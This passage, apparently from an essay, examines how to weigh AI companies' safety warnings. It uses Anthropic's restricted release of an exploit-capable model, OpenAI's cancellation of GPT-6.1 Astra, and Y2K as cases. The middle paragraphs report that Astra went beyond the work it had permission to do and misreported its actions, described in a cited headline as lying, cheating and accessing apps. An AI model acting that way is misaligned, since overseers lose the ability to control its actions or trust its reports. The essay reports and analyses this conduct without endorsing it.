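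Anthropic could not easily have copied the GPT-2 method. A smaller version of Mythos Preview might seem harmless because it failed at one step of every exploit, while the full version completed all the steps. False news stories also do harm gradually, whereas an attacker with a working exploit can steal a hospital's records in a night. Anthropic instead began with a small group of users, which was safer but taught the public less about what criminals would do with the model.

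OpenAI gave a very different kind of warning in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

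Anthropic had announced that its model was extraordinarily capable, while OpenAI was admitting a defect in its own. Few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had little reason to invent the problem. If a company would admit such a defect 50% of the time when it was real and 2% of the time when it wasn't, its admission should raise a reader's belief that the defect is real from 30% to 91%, even without an outside test.

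The decision also seems to have been expensive. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. But the defects that made it unsafe would have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it too. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new product to sell, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The cancellation is strong evidence that the defects were real, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model its customers wanted.

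### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

People who act on a warning may prevent the events that would have shown it was right. The Y2K problem is a well-known example. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might have calculated as if it were 1900. Governments and companies spent years and enormous sums repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

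That conclusion doesn't follow, because the repairs might be why so little went wrong. But the quiet New Year doesn't prove the experts right, either. Countries that did less provide better evidence. Some spent much less on repairs than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries often relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired.

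The problem is harder with Mythos Preview than it was with Y2K, because nobody knows when a criminal will discover a particular flaw, whereas the timing of the Y2K faults was known in advance.

A company can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count against its warning. Jack Clark did part of this by giving dates for when similar models would arrive, as did Cheng and colleagues, but neither forecast how many attacks would follow. Anthropic could have said, for example, that it expected criminals to use AI to exploit at least 50 previously unknown flaws within six months of a comparable open-weight model's release.

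Researchers could also collect some of the missing evidence by connecting decoy servers to the internet, some running repaired software and others running the old versions, and recording every attack. If attackers often broke into the old versions and rarely into the repaired ones, the repairs were probably preventing real harm. If attackers ignored the flaws, the flaws were probably less useful to them than Anthropic had feared, although a careful attacker might recognize a decoy and save a valuable exploit for a real target.
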